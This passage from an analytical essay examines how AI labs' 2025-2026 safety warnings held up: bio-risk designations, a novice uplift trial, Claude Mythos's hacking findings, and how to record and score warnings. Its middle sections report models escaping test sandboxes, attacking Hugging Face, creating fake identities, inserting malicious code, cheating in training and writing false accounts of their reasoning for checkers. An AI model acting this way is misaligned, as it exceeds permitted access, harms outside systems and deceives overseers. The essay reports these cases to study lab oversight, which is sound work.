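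OpenAI made a similar precautionary designation in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought releasing the model without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same designation, again without definitive evidence.

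Both companies released their models with added software that screens for dangerous requests, and OpenAI also had experts review suspicious ones. Anthropic expected its screening to need moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate questions. These drawbacks are small compared with those of cancelling a release, so a fairly small chance of danger could justify the screening. In June 2026, however, an anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and complained about the safeguards on a later model, Fable 5. The biologist argued that if every model had the safeguards Fable 5 had at its release, people could not ask about their own health problems or undergraduate coursework.

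Written tests were an important reason for the designations. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a good written answer may not help someone who has never handled a pipette.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. All of them worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic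 sequence. The main measure was how many people succeeded at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
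| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This seems to count against the designations. The participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The researchers had the companies' screening software turned off, so the companies can't claim that their safeguards prevented a larger effect. The forecasters had also expected AI to more than double the success rate, and their error is a reason to be more sceptical of similar forecasts about biology.

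But the main comparison depends on only nine participants who succeeded. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with success so rare, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success.

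Suppose that before the trial someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that the models doubled those odds and a 90 percent chance that they made no difference. The trial's counts are about 2.4 times more likely if the models made no difference than if they doubled the odds, so the 10 percent should fall to about 4 percent. A company that considers its safeguards worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of danger should still keep them.

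Other measures in the trial favoured the models slightly. In the group with AI, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. They decided on this combined analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

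The companies were also worried about people unlike the average volunteer. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst case, since a determined user might get more out of the models. For example, forty percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But the trial gives only weak support to this argument, because participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

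The trial of mid-2025 models is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed the novices' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Developers can reduce errors of this kind, whereas better chatbots might not help much if the novices had failed mostly because they lacked manual skill.

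Models already help novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes one comparison from this work, on a difficult virology test. Leading experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the newest models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help. Even on computer-based tasks, novices evidently failed to use much of the models' ability.

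Both experiments could also overstate the danger. The laboratory trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its DNA task was easier than a real one. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that it is very hard to test the risk from beginning to end. The researcher David Manheim points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that few people want to carry out such an attack.

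The designations therefore remain undecided. The companies were right that they couldn't rule out the danger, and the best available trial suggests that their mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most. Anthropic had said that it might remove the extra protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it did not say which test result would persuade it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that a year later Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use one of its newer models to develop such weapons. A company can give that answer about every new model, so the uncertainty will damage its credibility unless it names the evidence that would settle the question.

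### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Journalists immediately compared this with GPT-2. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer since 2019 had called a system too dangerous for the public. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix security flaws before criminals had a similar model. More than 40 other organisations got access.

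OpenAI had offered samples of text in 2019. Anthropic offered findings that programmers could check, at least in part. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists the main ones:

- Mythos found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.
- It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times.
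- In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic also claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could not check most of them because 99 percent were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

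The best outside evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that got early access to Mythos. The model succeeded at 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the institute acknowledged that its test systems lacked many defences found in real ones. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He thought the model was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said that a large share of his colleagues considered it roughly what they had expected.

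Some critics doubted the claims themselves. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended a critique by the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf and bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic claimed. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the 244-page report on the model gave no count of previously unknown flaws and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to exist.

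A false-positive rate would show how much checking a person must do before the model's reports are useful. If nine reports in ten are wrong, attackers and defenders will both spend most of their time on flaws that don't exist. The rate matters less for the Firefox exploits, because a program that takes over its target shows that the flaw is real. But Anthropic ran that test itself, and outsiders would still need to know the conditions.

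Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" from 198 manually reviewed reports. In about 90 percent of these, expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. Extrapolating from a sample is a valid method. If the 198 were selected at random, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 85 and 94 percent. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the rate for the rest could be much lower. Critics were right to ask how the reports were chosen, but the absence of that information doesn't show that Anthropic's claim was false.

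Independent programmers had meanwhile noticed a change in AI tools generally. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor until "the world switched" about a month earlier. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was justified this time.

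### The release in June

Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Claude Fable 5. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took this as proof that the warning had been hype. He wrote that the world had not ended, Anthropic's valuation had jumped, and anyone who could pay could now use the supposedly dangerous model. He noted that some of the same people had worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and summed up their method as "scare, hype, release".

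According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic released two new versions in June instead of giving the public the model it had withheld. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners at first. Fable 5 was the same model behind screening software that either refused requests about hacking, biology and some other subjects or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic had announced in April that it would develop safeguards and then make models of this class widely available, so following that plan did not amount to admitting that its original warning was false.

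Marcus's argument works better against the claim that the danger was too great for any safeguard, but Anthropic had not made that claim. Two quiet months also do not show that the original model was harmless, since criminals had no access to it. Testing his accusation would require independent testers to attack realistic defences with the unrestricted model. It would also help to know how often users get past Fable's screening, because if that is easy, the two versions are equally dangerous.

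Marcus may still be right about Anthropic's motives. The company profited from the attention, and its evidence was incomplete. In April he had credited it with "admirable restraint" for withholding a potentially dangerous model, while warning that outsiders could not tell real concern from marketing. He concluded that governments should oversee such releases, and that conclusion holds whether or not Anthropic was exaggerating.

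The American government took the warnings seriously, possibly more so than Anthropic wanted. Soon after the June release, it issued an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic took the model down and later put it back on sale. The biologist on Cremieux's blog thought the company was partly to blame for the directive because it had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. The directive shows that a company can't always control the consequences of its warnings. It isn't independent evidence of danger, because officials may have been relying on Anthropic's own descriptions.

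The warning about Mythos was largely correct about what the model could do. Anthropic also wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and nothing so far has confirmed or refuted that.

### Models that entered other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic's models did not have to escape because someone had accidentally given them an internet connection. Both cases are evidence that models may misuse access they were never supposed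 to have, but only OpenAI's is evidence that they can defeat a barrier.

The AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the institute documented 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a publicly developed program. Most came from Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings also make it harder to dismiss the April warning about Mythos as pure hype, though they don't show how well the model would do against strong defences.

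Anthropic had published a small example in April. During a test, an early version of Mythos Preview had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. The company reported that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic considered the risks manageable and warned partners not to leave the model unsupervised where it could do damage that was hard to undo.

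That warning was correct about the behaviour, and within four months Anthropic had to report that its own models had reached real systems. As in the case of the e-mails that OpenAI's executives set aside, the people in charge knew about this kind of failure before it occurred. But the known damage was limited. The incidents confirm that capable models sometimes break rules to finish a task, but they don't show whether later models will cause a catastrophe by doing so.

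### One company pauses and the other does not

The two companies drew opposite conclusions in August about whether to pause. On August 14 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. It raised its estimate, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions in a serious situation. Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later OpenAI announced its two-week pause in one kind of training. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if models became more capable faster than it could make them safe.

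Both positions could be reasonable, since the need for a pause depends on how good a company's safeguards already are. But Anthropic's own report gave reason to doubt its confidence. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the report described an unreleased model that employees were using heavily for programming and other work. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in models' abilities. A good result on a test that can't detect further progress is weak evidence of safety.

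Anthropic changed course within weeks. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by September 9 both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. Neither stopped for long. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on September 1 OpenAI announced it would release Astra broadly, with the strongest hacking functions limited at first to trusted testers.

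Later in September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model its researchers had found more deceptive than its predecessor. Inc. Russia reports that on November 18 the company called this a delay and said developers needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards. OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff watch what models are doing inside the company and stop them. By late November it was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

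The successor's release does not by itself show that the concern about GPT-6.1 was exaggerated, because OpenAI may have corrected the fault in between, and the researchers objected only to GPT-6.1's behaviour. OpenAI withheld that model, so its effect on the public will stay unknown. If the company gave outsiders access, they could repeat the tests and compare how often each version lied about its work.

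### Whether safety staff regained their standing

After July 2026, executives did more of what worried staff wanted than they had before. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that a researcher had left OpenAI over ethical concerns the same week another announced he was leaving Anthropic. That month Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its models became too capable. By November OpenAI had paused training and held back a finished model. To improve security, Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

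Executives may have changed their minds about the danger without trusting safety staff any more than before. Someone who can read the record of a model attacking another company doesn't have to trust the colleague who predicted it. Still, the staff who warned about poor monitoring were right about something important, which ought to help them next time, just as the hospital nurses responded faster after a real alarm.

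The best evidence of renewed credibility is OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' test results, when nobody had reported any public harm from the model. But the decision came soon after an embarrassing summer, when another incident would have been very damaging, so executives might have been just as careful even if they trusted the researchers no more than they had in the spring.

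Fear of losing employees may also have played a part. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost Heidecke, its head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and two other people who had led safety work. Executives who pause training to keep staff are responding to the staff's bargaining power and may not believe their warnings.

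People with contacts in the labs disagree about when attitudes changed. An unnamed source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face began a broader shift in thinking about how to build larger models safely. But according to IBTimes UK, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that people he knew at the labs had begun to change their minds in June, because models were more persistent and did better in internal tests. If he is right, ordinary test results had persuaded some people before the companies announced any of the incidents. He doesn't say whether the people he knew included executives.

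Employees also became more willing to speak publicly. In July more than 1,300 people at several labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two senior employees there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported him. Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee what models are thinking, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to give models the right values, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Employees who feared for their jobs would be unlikely to write this under their own names.

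Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about safety staff than it first appears. He had worked on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, not on finding their dangers. He also didn't complain that colleagues had dismissed a warning because of an earlier mistake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected any rival to behave less responsibly. If he was right, people at a company can believe the warnings and still go ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called his departure all the more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity.

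The Axios report of November 24 suggests that many employees still felt they had too little influence. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes it in detail. Axios's sources described models that cheated to score well in training, and said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people checking them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks.

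This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior people worry more, unless he meant researchers and the Axios sources meant chief executives. At least one OpenAI executive shared some of the employees' concerns. Two days before the report, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published an essay proposing limits for the whole industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well labs understood their models. Freedom Bunker reported that Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Such limits would bind OpenAI only if its competitors agreed, so the company gives up less by supporting them than by stopping alone.

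In 2026, the clearest references to past false alarms came from people outside the companies. Marcus cited GPT-2, and flyingpenguin took the title of its post from the fable. Investors may have brought some of this doubt closer to the companies' leaders. Axios cites a report in The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, though another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. None of these accounts quotes an executive who rejected a warning in 2026 because an earlier one had been false.

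Employees may also find it easier to convince each other than to convince the public. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, noted that an unreleased Anthropic model produced about 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, in one 36-hour research run. He estimated that a customer on the most generous $200-a-month plan could get about three million in the same time, from a weaker model. Colleagues can judge a warning by looking at a run like that, but outsiders have to take the employees' word for it, as they did with GPT-2, until a company lets independent testers use the model.

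## Recording and scoring warnings so that they can be judged fairly

A lab can avoid disputes like the one over GPT-2 by recording each warning in a standard form and setting a date to check it. With enough warnings, it can also calculate how accurate each person's probabilities are, but most labs won't have enough.

### The warning record

The entries below are for Larch 3, a fictional model that writes and runs code. Employees are about to start using it, and safety staff want to keep it off the internet.

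| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Larch 3 uses a password without permission and changes data on another organisation's computers, at a cost of about $20 million |
| Probability | 10% without the precaution, 2% with it |
| Time span | March 2 to May 31 |
| Model and access | The version of February 26, used by employees, with tools and an internet connection |
| Precaution and its cost | No internet connection for those three months; about $500,000 in lost working time |
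| Evidence that would cancel the warning | In 5,000 test runs, the model never uses a password that testers have left within its reach |
| Review date | June 15 |

On these figures, the precaution lowers the risk by eight percentage points. Eight percent of $20 million is $1.6 million, more than three times the cost, so the request is sensible if the estimates are sound. Staff need to give both probabilities because the precaution changes what happens. If they wrote only "10 percent" and the company then cut the connection, nobody could tell whether three months without an incident counted against their warning.

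The harm should be an event that an outsider could recognise. "Larch 3 crosses our danger threshold" would be a poor entry, because companies rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons between its risk reports of February and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold went from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A January forecast that its models would cross the threshold by summer could therefore be right under the old wording and wrong under the new.

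The record should also name the exact model version. When a lab retrains a model, as OpenAI may have done between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, staff should write a new record.

The executive who makes the decision should also record a probability. An executive who put the danger at 1 percent, with the same estimate of how much of it the precaution would prevent, would expect to save only $160,000 and would refuse to spend $500,000. Reviewers could later compare the two forecasts and, over several years, see whether the gap between them widens after a false alarm.

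Company lawyers may dislike these records. In an American lawsuit the other side can usually demand relevant documents, and a written estimate of a 10 percent chance of harm would look terrible if the company went ahead and the harm occurred. But staff who have no form to fill in will express the same worry in e-mails, as OpenAI's employees did in 2026, and e-mails are less likely to include the downsides of the precaution or the reasons for going ahead. A complete record may help a company that had good reasons, though it will hurt one that had none. That risk gives executives, but no one else, a reason to resist keeping such records.

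Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers one way to limit the legal risk. The company promises to show its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, but may withhold passages from outside reviewers if sharing them would endanger its legal right to keep them confidential. It expects to withhold passages rarely. A lab could treat warning records the same way.

Staff should fill in the same form for models they clear, perhaps entering a probability of 0.5 percent and recommending no precaution. Otherwise colleagues will have no record of the times staff were right not to raise an alarm, and those times ought to restore trust after a false alarm. If someone clears a dangerous model, the form also gives others a forecast to check.

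### Judging the decision before learning the outcome

On June 15, someone who neither gave the Larch 3 warning nor decided what to do about it should gather the evidence and sort the case:

- Danger realised: the model used a password without permission and changed another organisation's data.
- Danger prevented: the company cut the connection, nothing happened, and separate evidence shows that the model would probably have done harm. It may have used planted passwords in tests, for example.
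- Danger absent: nothing happened, and neither the tests nor a search of the logs found any sign that the model would do this.
- Not yet due: the period has not ended, perhaps because employees started using the model later than planned.

Some cases fit none of these categories. If employees kept the internet connection and the model used planted passwords in tests but never a real one, reviewers should record a near miss, because the danger existed and the company was lucky. If they can't tell whether a danger was absent or prevented, they should leave the case open.

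Reviewers need to search properly before recording "danger absent". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anyone reviewing a warning about this earlier would probably have recorded a false alarm.

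Other people should judge whether the decision was a good one before they learn how the case ended. They would see only what was available on the day, such as the record, the test results and the executive's reasons. They would write down the probability they would have given and whether the precaution was worth taking. Asking reviewers to ignore an outcome they know is a poor substitute, since people in the experiments on outcome bias were swayed by outcomes even when they thought outcomes should not count.

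Everybody in a lab will know how a famous case ended, so it is easier to hold this review within weeks of the decision, before there is an outcome. METR (2026) did something similar with part of Anthropic's Risk Report of February. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It could make this judgment without waiting for a catastrophe and without claiming that the conclusion was false. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what it thought first.

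A cut-off date for evidence has a similar effect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The report came out in October, but Anthropic (2025) explained that the report relied largely on evidence from before August 20, when the draft went to reviewers. Later edits clarified what the situation had been and added no new safeguards. Anyone who wants to judge the report fairly therefore knows roughly what its writers could have known.

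Anthropic's current policy is less careful about this. When the company starts using a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision appears reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information". Before seeing the new information, reviewers could judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time. After seeing it, they could judge whether the company should decide differently now.

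### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Suppose staff give ten warnings at 10 percent each, and one comes true. Each of the nine warnings that don't come true adds 0.1² = 0.01, and the one that does adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The total is 0.90, so the average score is 0.09. Forecasts of 0 percent every time would have scored 0.10, and forecasts of 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

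The gap between 0.09 and 0.10 is tiny, and luck can easily reverse it:

| Warnings that come true, out of ten | Always 0% | Always 10% | Always 20% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.00** | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.10 | **0.09** | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.17 | **0.16** | 0.25 |

A different forecaster gets the best score each time. Even if every danger has a 10 percent chance of happening, the person who says 10 percent has only a 39 percent chance of scoring best of the four. After 50 independent warnings, the person who always said 0 percent still has an 11 percent chance of being ahead of the person who said 10 percent. Safety staff give only a few serious warnings a year, so no lab will be able to rank its staff this way for decades, and by then the models and most of the staff will have changed.

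Staff can get more cases to score by predicting things that happen sooner and more often. For example, the Larch 3 team might say there is an 80 percent chance that the model will use a planted password at least once in testing. If one person says 80 percent each time and is right four times in five, and another always says 50 percent, the second person has less than a 1 percent chance of having the better score after 50 independent predictions.

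Anthropic already has a test that would suit this, because staff could forecast the next model's score before anyone runs the test and learn within days how close they were. According to Mowshowitz, the test measures how often a model can find the cause of research problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.

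Twenty predictions about one model are worth less than twenty about different models, because one mistaken assumption could make them all wrong. Labs should score predictions about test results separately from predictions about what criminals will do.

### Silence and gaming

The Brier score rewards honesty, at least on average. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is

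q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

They can't change the first part, and the second is zero only if they report what they believe. A researcher who believes 5 percent but reports 50 percent to get attention can expect to worsen their score on that case by about 0.20.

The formula penalises keeping quiet much less. A researcher who believes 3 percent but reports 0 adds only 0.0009 to their score on average, even though a company with a 1 percent threshold would want to know about the danger. The formula therefore hardly distinguishes a careful forecaster of rare dangers from one who dismisses them all. A lab should also list every danger that occurred or nearly occurred, along with the probability each person had given it beforehand.

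People who know that colleagues will score them may also keep quiet out of embarrassment. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to collect data on their accuracy because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism. That fear is reasonable when there are few cases, since most of the difference between two people's scores will be luck. A lab can reduce the fear by giving individual scores only to the person concerned, keeping them out of pay and promotion decisions, and publishing results only for whole teams. It should also require a number for every release, including those staff clear, so that nobody can avoid a score by saying nothing.

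Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Suppose the person with ten warnings at 10 percent, one of which came true, adds forecasts of 1 percent for 40 harmless models. Their score falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, with no gain in skill. Colleagues should therefore compare people only on questions that all of them answered, and someone else should choose the questions and decide the outcomes. A tester who forecasts that a model will misbehave should not run that test, since a little extra effort might make the forecast come true.

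Executives can also distort the record unintentionally by acting on a warning, because the harm may then not occur and reviewers can't fairly score the original probability. The warnings left to score are mostly those that executives ignored. If executives are any good at recognising well-founded warnings, the ignored ones will make safety staff look more alarmist than they are. Predictions about test results mostly avoid this problem, because testers can run the test whatever executives decide about the release.

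### Whether people can learn to give good probabilities

Security officials judged probabilities poorly in the largest study of how well they do so. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who gave 63,130 estimates of how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of those scored did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

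They also leaned towards believing whatever Friedman asked about. He asked half of a group how likely a statement was to be true, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked the other half about the reverse. The two average answers should have added up to about 100 percent, but they added up to 110. Staff whom a lab asks only "How likely is it that this model is dangerous?" may likewise lean towards believing that it is. The lab could instead ask half of them how likely the model is to stay within its permissions, and compare the answers.

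Friedman tested a brief training exercise in which 689 randomly chosen people spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 people who did not read this (lower is better). The effect is real but modest, and even the trained group did worse than someone who always answers 50 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers, which helps overconfident people but could hurt someone who was right to answer 1 percent. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so he couldn't tell whether the effect lasted. He cites better evidence for longer courses, including one of about an hour that improved the accuracy of volunteers in a forecasting tournament.

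Professional analysts have done much better in their written work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made over about six years. They found the forecasts well calibrated, meaning the probabilities roughly matched how often the events happened. If anything, the analysts were underconfident. Friedman suggests that organisations may correct their members' intuitions, sometimes too much. His officials answered dozens of survey questions quickly, whereas the Canadians were writing reports for their government. A lab's formal warnings are more like the Canadian reports, while a remark in a meeting is more like a survey answer. Neither study provides much evidence about dangers as rare as one in a hundred.

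Writing probabilities as numbers has a clearer benefit, because readers can take the same phrase to mean different probabilities. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners thought it had about a 30 percent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

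Vague words also make forecasts impossible to score. In Mandel and Barnes (2017), *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts used terms that the researchers could translate into probabilities, so the other 44 percent went unscored. Even clear terms lose information, because they group probabilities into a few broad categories. When researchers rounded hundreds of thousands of numerical forecasts about world politics to similar categories, the forecasts became less accurate.

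Using numbers doesn't cure overconfidence. Friedman had some officials answer in words, and they were about as overconfident as the rest, with the statements they called "almost certain" proving false 32 percent of the time. A lab that finds bare numbers misleadingly precise can pair them with words. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel gives examples of Canadian forecasts that do this, such as "very unlikely" with 1/10, and one also gives a period of six months. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting students made better use of advice when they could see the probability. Few organisations check their forecasts, however. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observe that most intelligence agencies don't track their accuracy and so don't know what biases they have.

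### Corrections that Anthropic has published

Anthropic has publicly corrected some of its own risk judgements. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it raised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because of a gap in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software that blocks dangerous biology requests had not covered the platforms where people rate and test the company's models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

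Anthropic then had a model search these exchanges, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised the February rating, because the danger had been greater than it knew, and wrote that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. Judged by outcomes alone, the earlier rating would have seemed right. The new rating doesn't show whether the February one was also careless, since that depends on whether the February writers should have thought to check those platforms.

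Anthropic made smaller corrections in April, when it added a dated list of changes to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview three days after publication. It clarified that certain statements about risk covered only failures like those already found in this model, not all future ones. It also acknowledged that testers had attacked only one key part of the monitoring system, when readers might have thought they had attacked all of it. Both changes made the report less reassuring, and anyone can see when the wording changed. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 revision of its GPT-2 passage came to light because other people had copied the original.

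The ratings are still too vague to score. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition. The August report raised the rating for models acting against people's intentions, while arguing that "very low" was probably still justified. Senior people had argued on both sides of that decision, according to a review that Anthropic had one of its own models write and then published. A one-word rating doesn't show how far apart they were. If each of them had written down a probability and a date, Anthropic could check in a year or two who had been closer.

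Both sets of corrections made Anthropic's earlier statements less reassuring. They are valuable, but a lab that wants people to believe its warnings also has to publish corrections in the other direction. Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 is an obvious candidate. The company could publish any probability its staff gave in May 2025 that the model needed the extra protections, and the probability they would give now, after the trial with 153 novices.

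## Decision rules that do not depend on who gives the warning

Safety staff give so few serious warnings that a lab may need decades to find out whose judgement is best. Until then, it can adopt rules that work the same way whoever raises the alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this, and factories, hospitals and airlines have used similar rules for much longer.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

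A threshold specifies which safeguard a lab will apply when a model reaches a given test result. A lab might decide in January that any model able to solve 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks will get no internet access. People argue about the figure before they know which model will reach it. In June, a tester who has raised three false alarms can trigger the safeguard as easily as the head of her team, because she only has to report a score.

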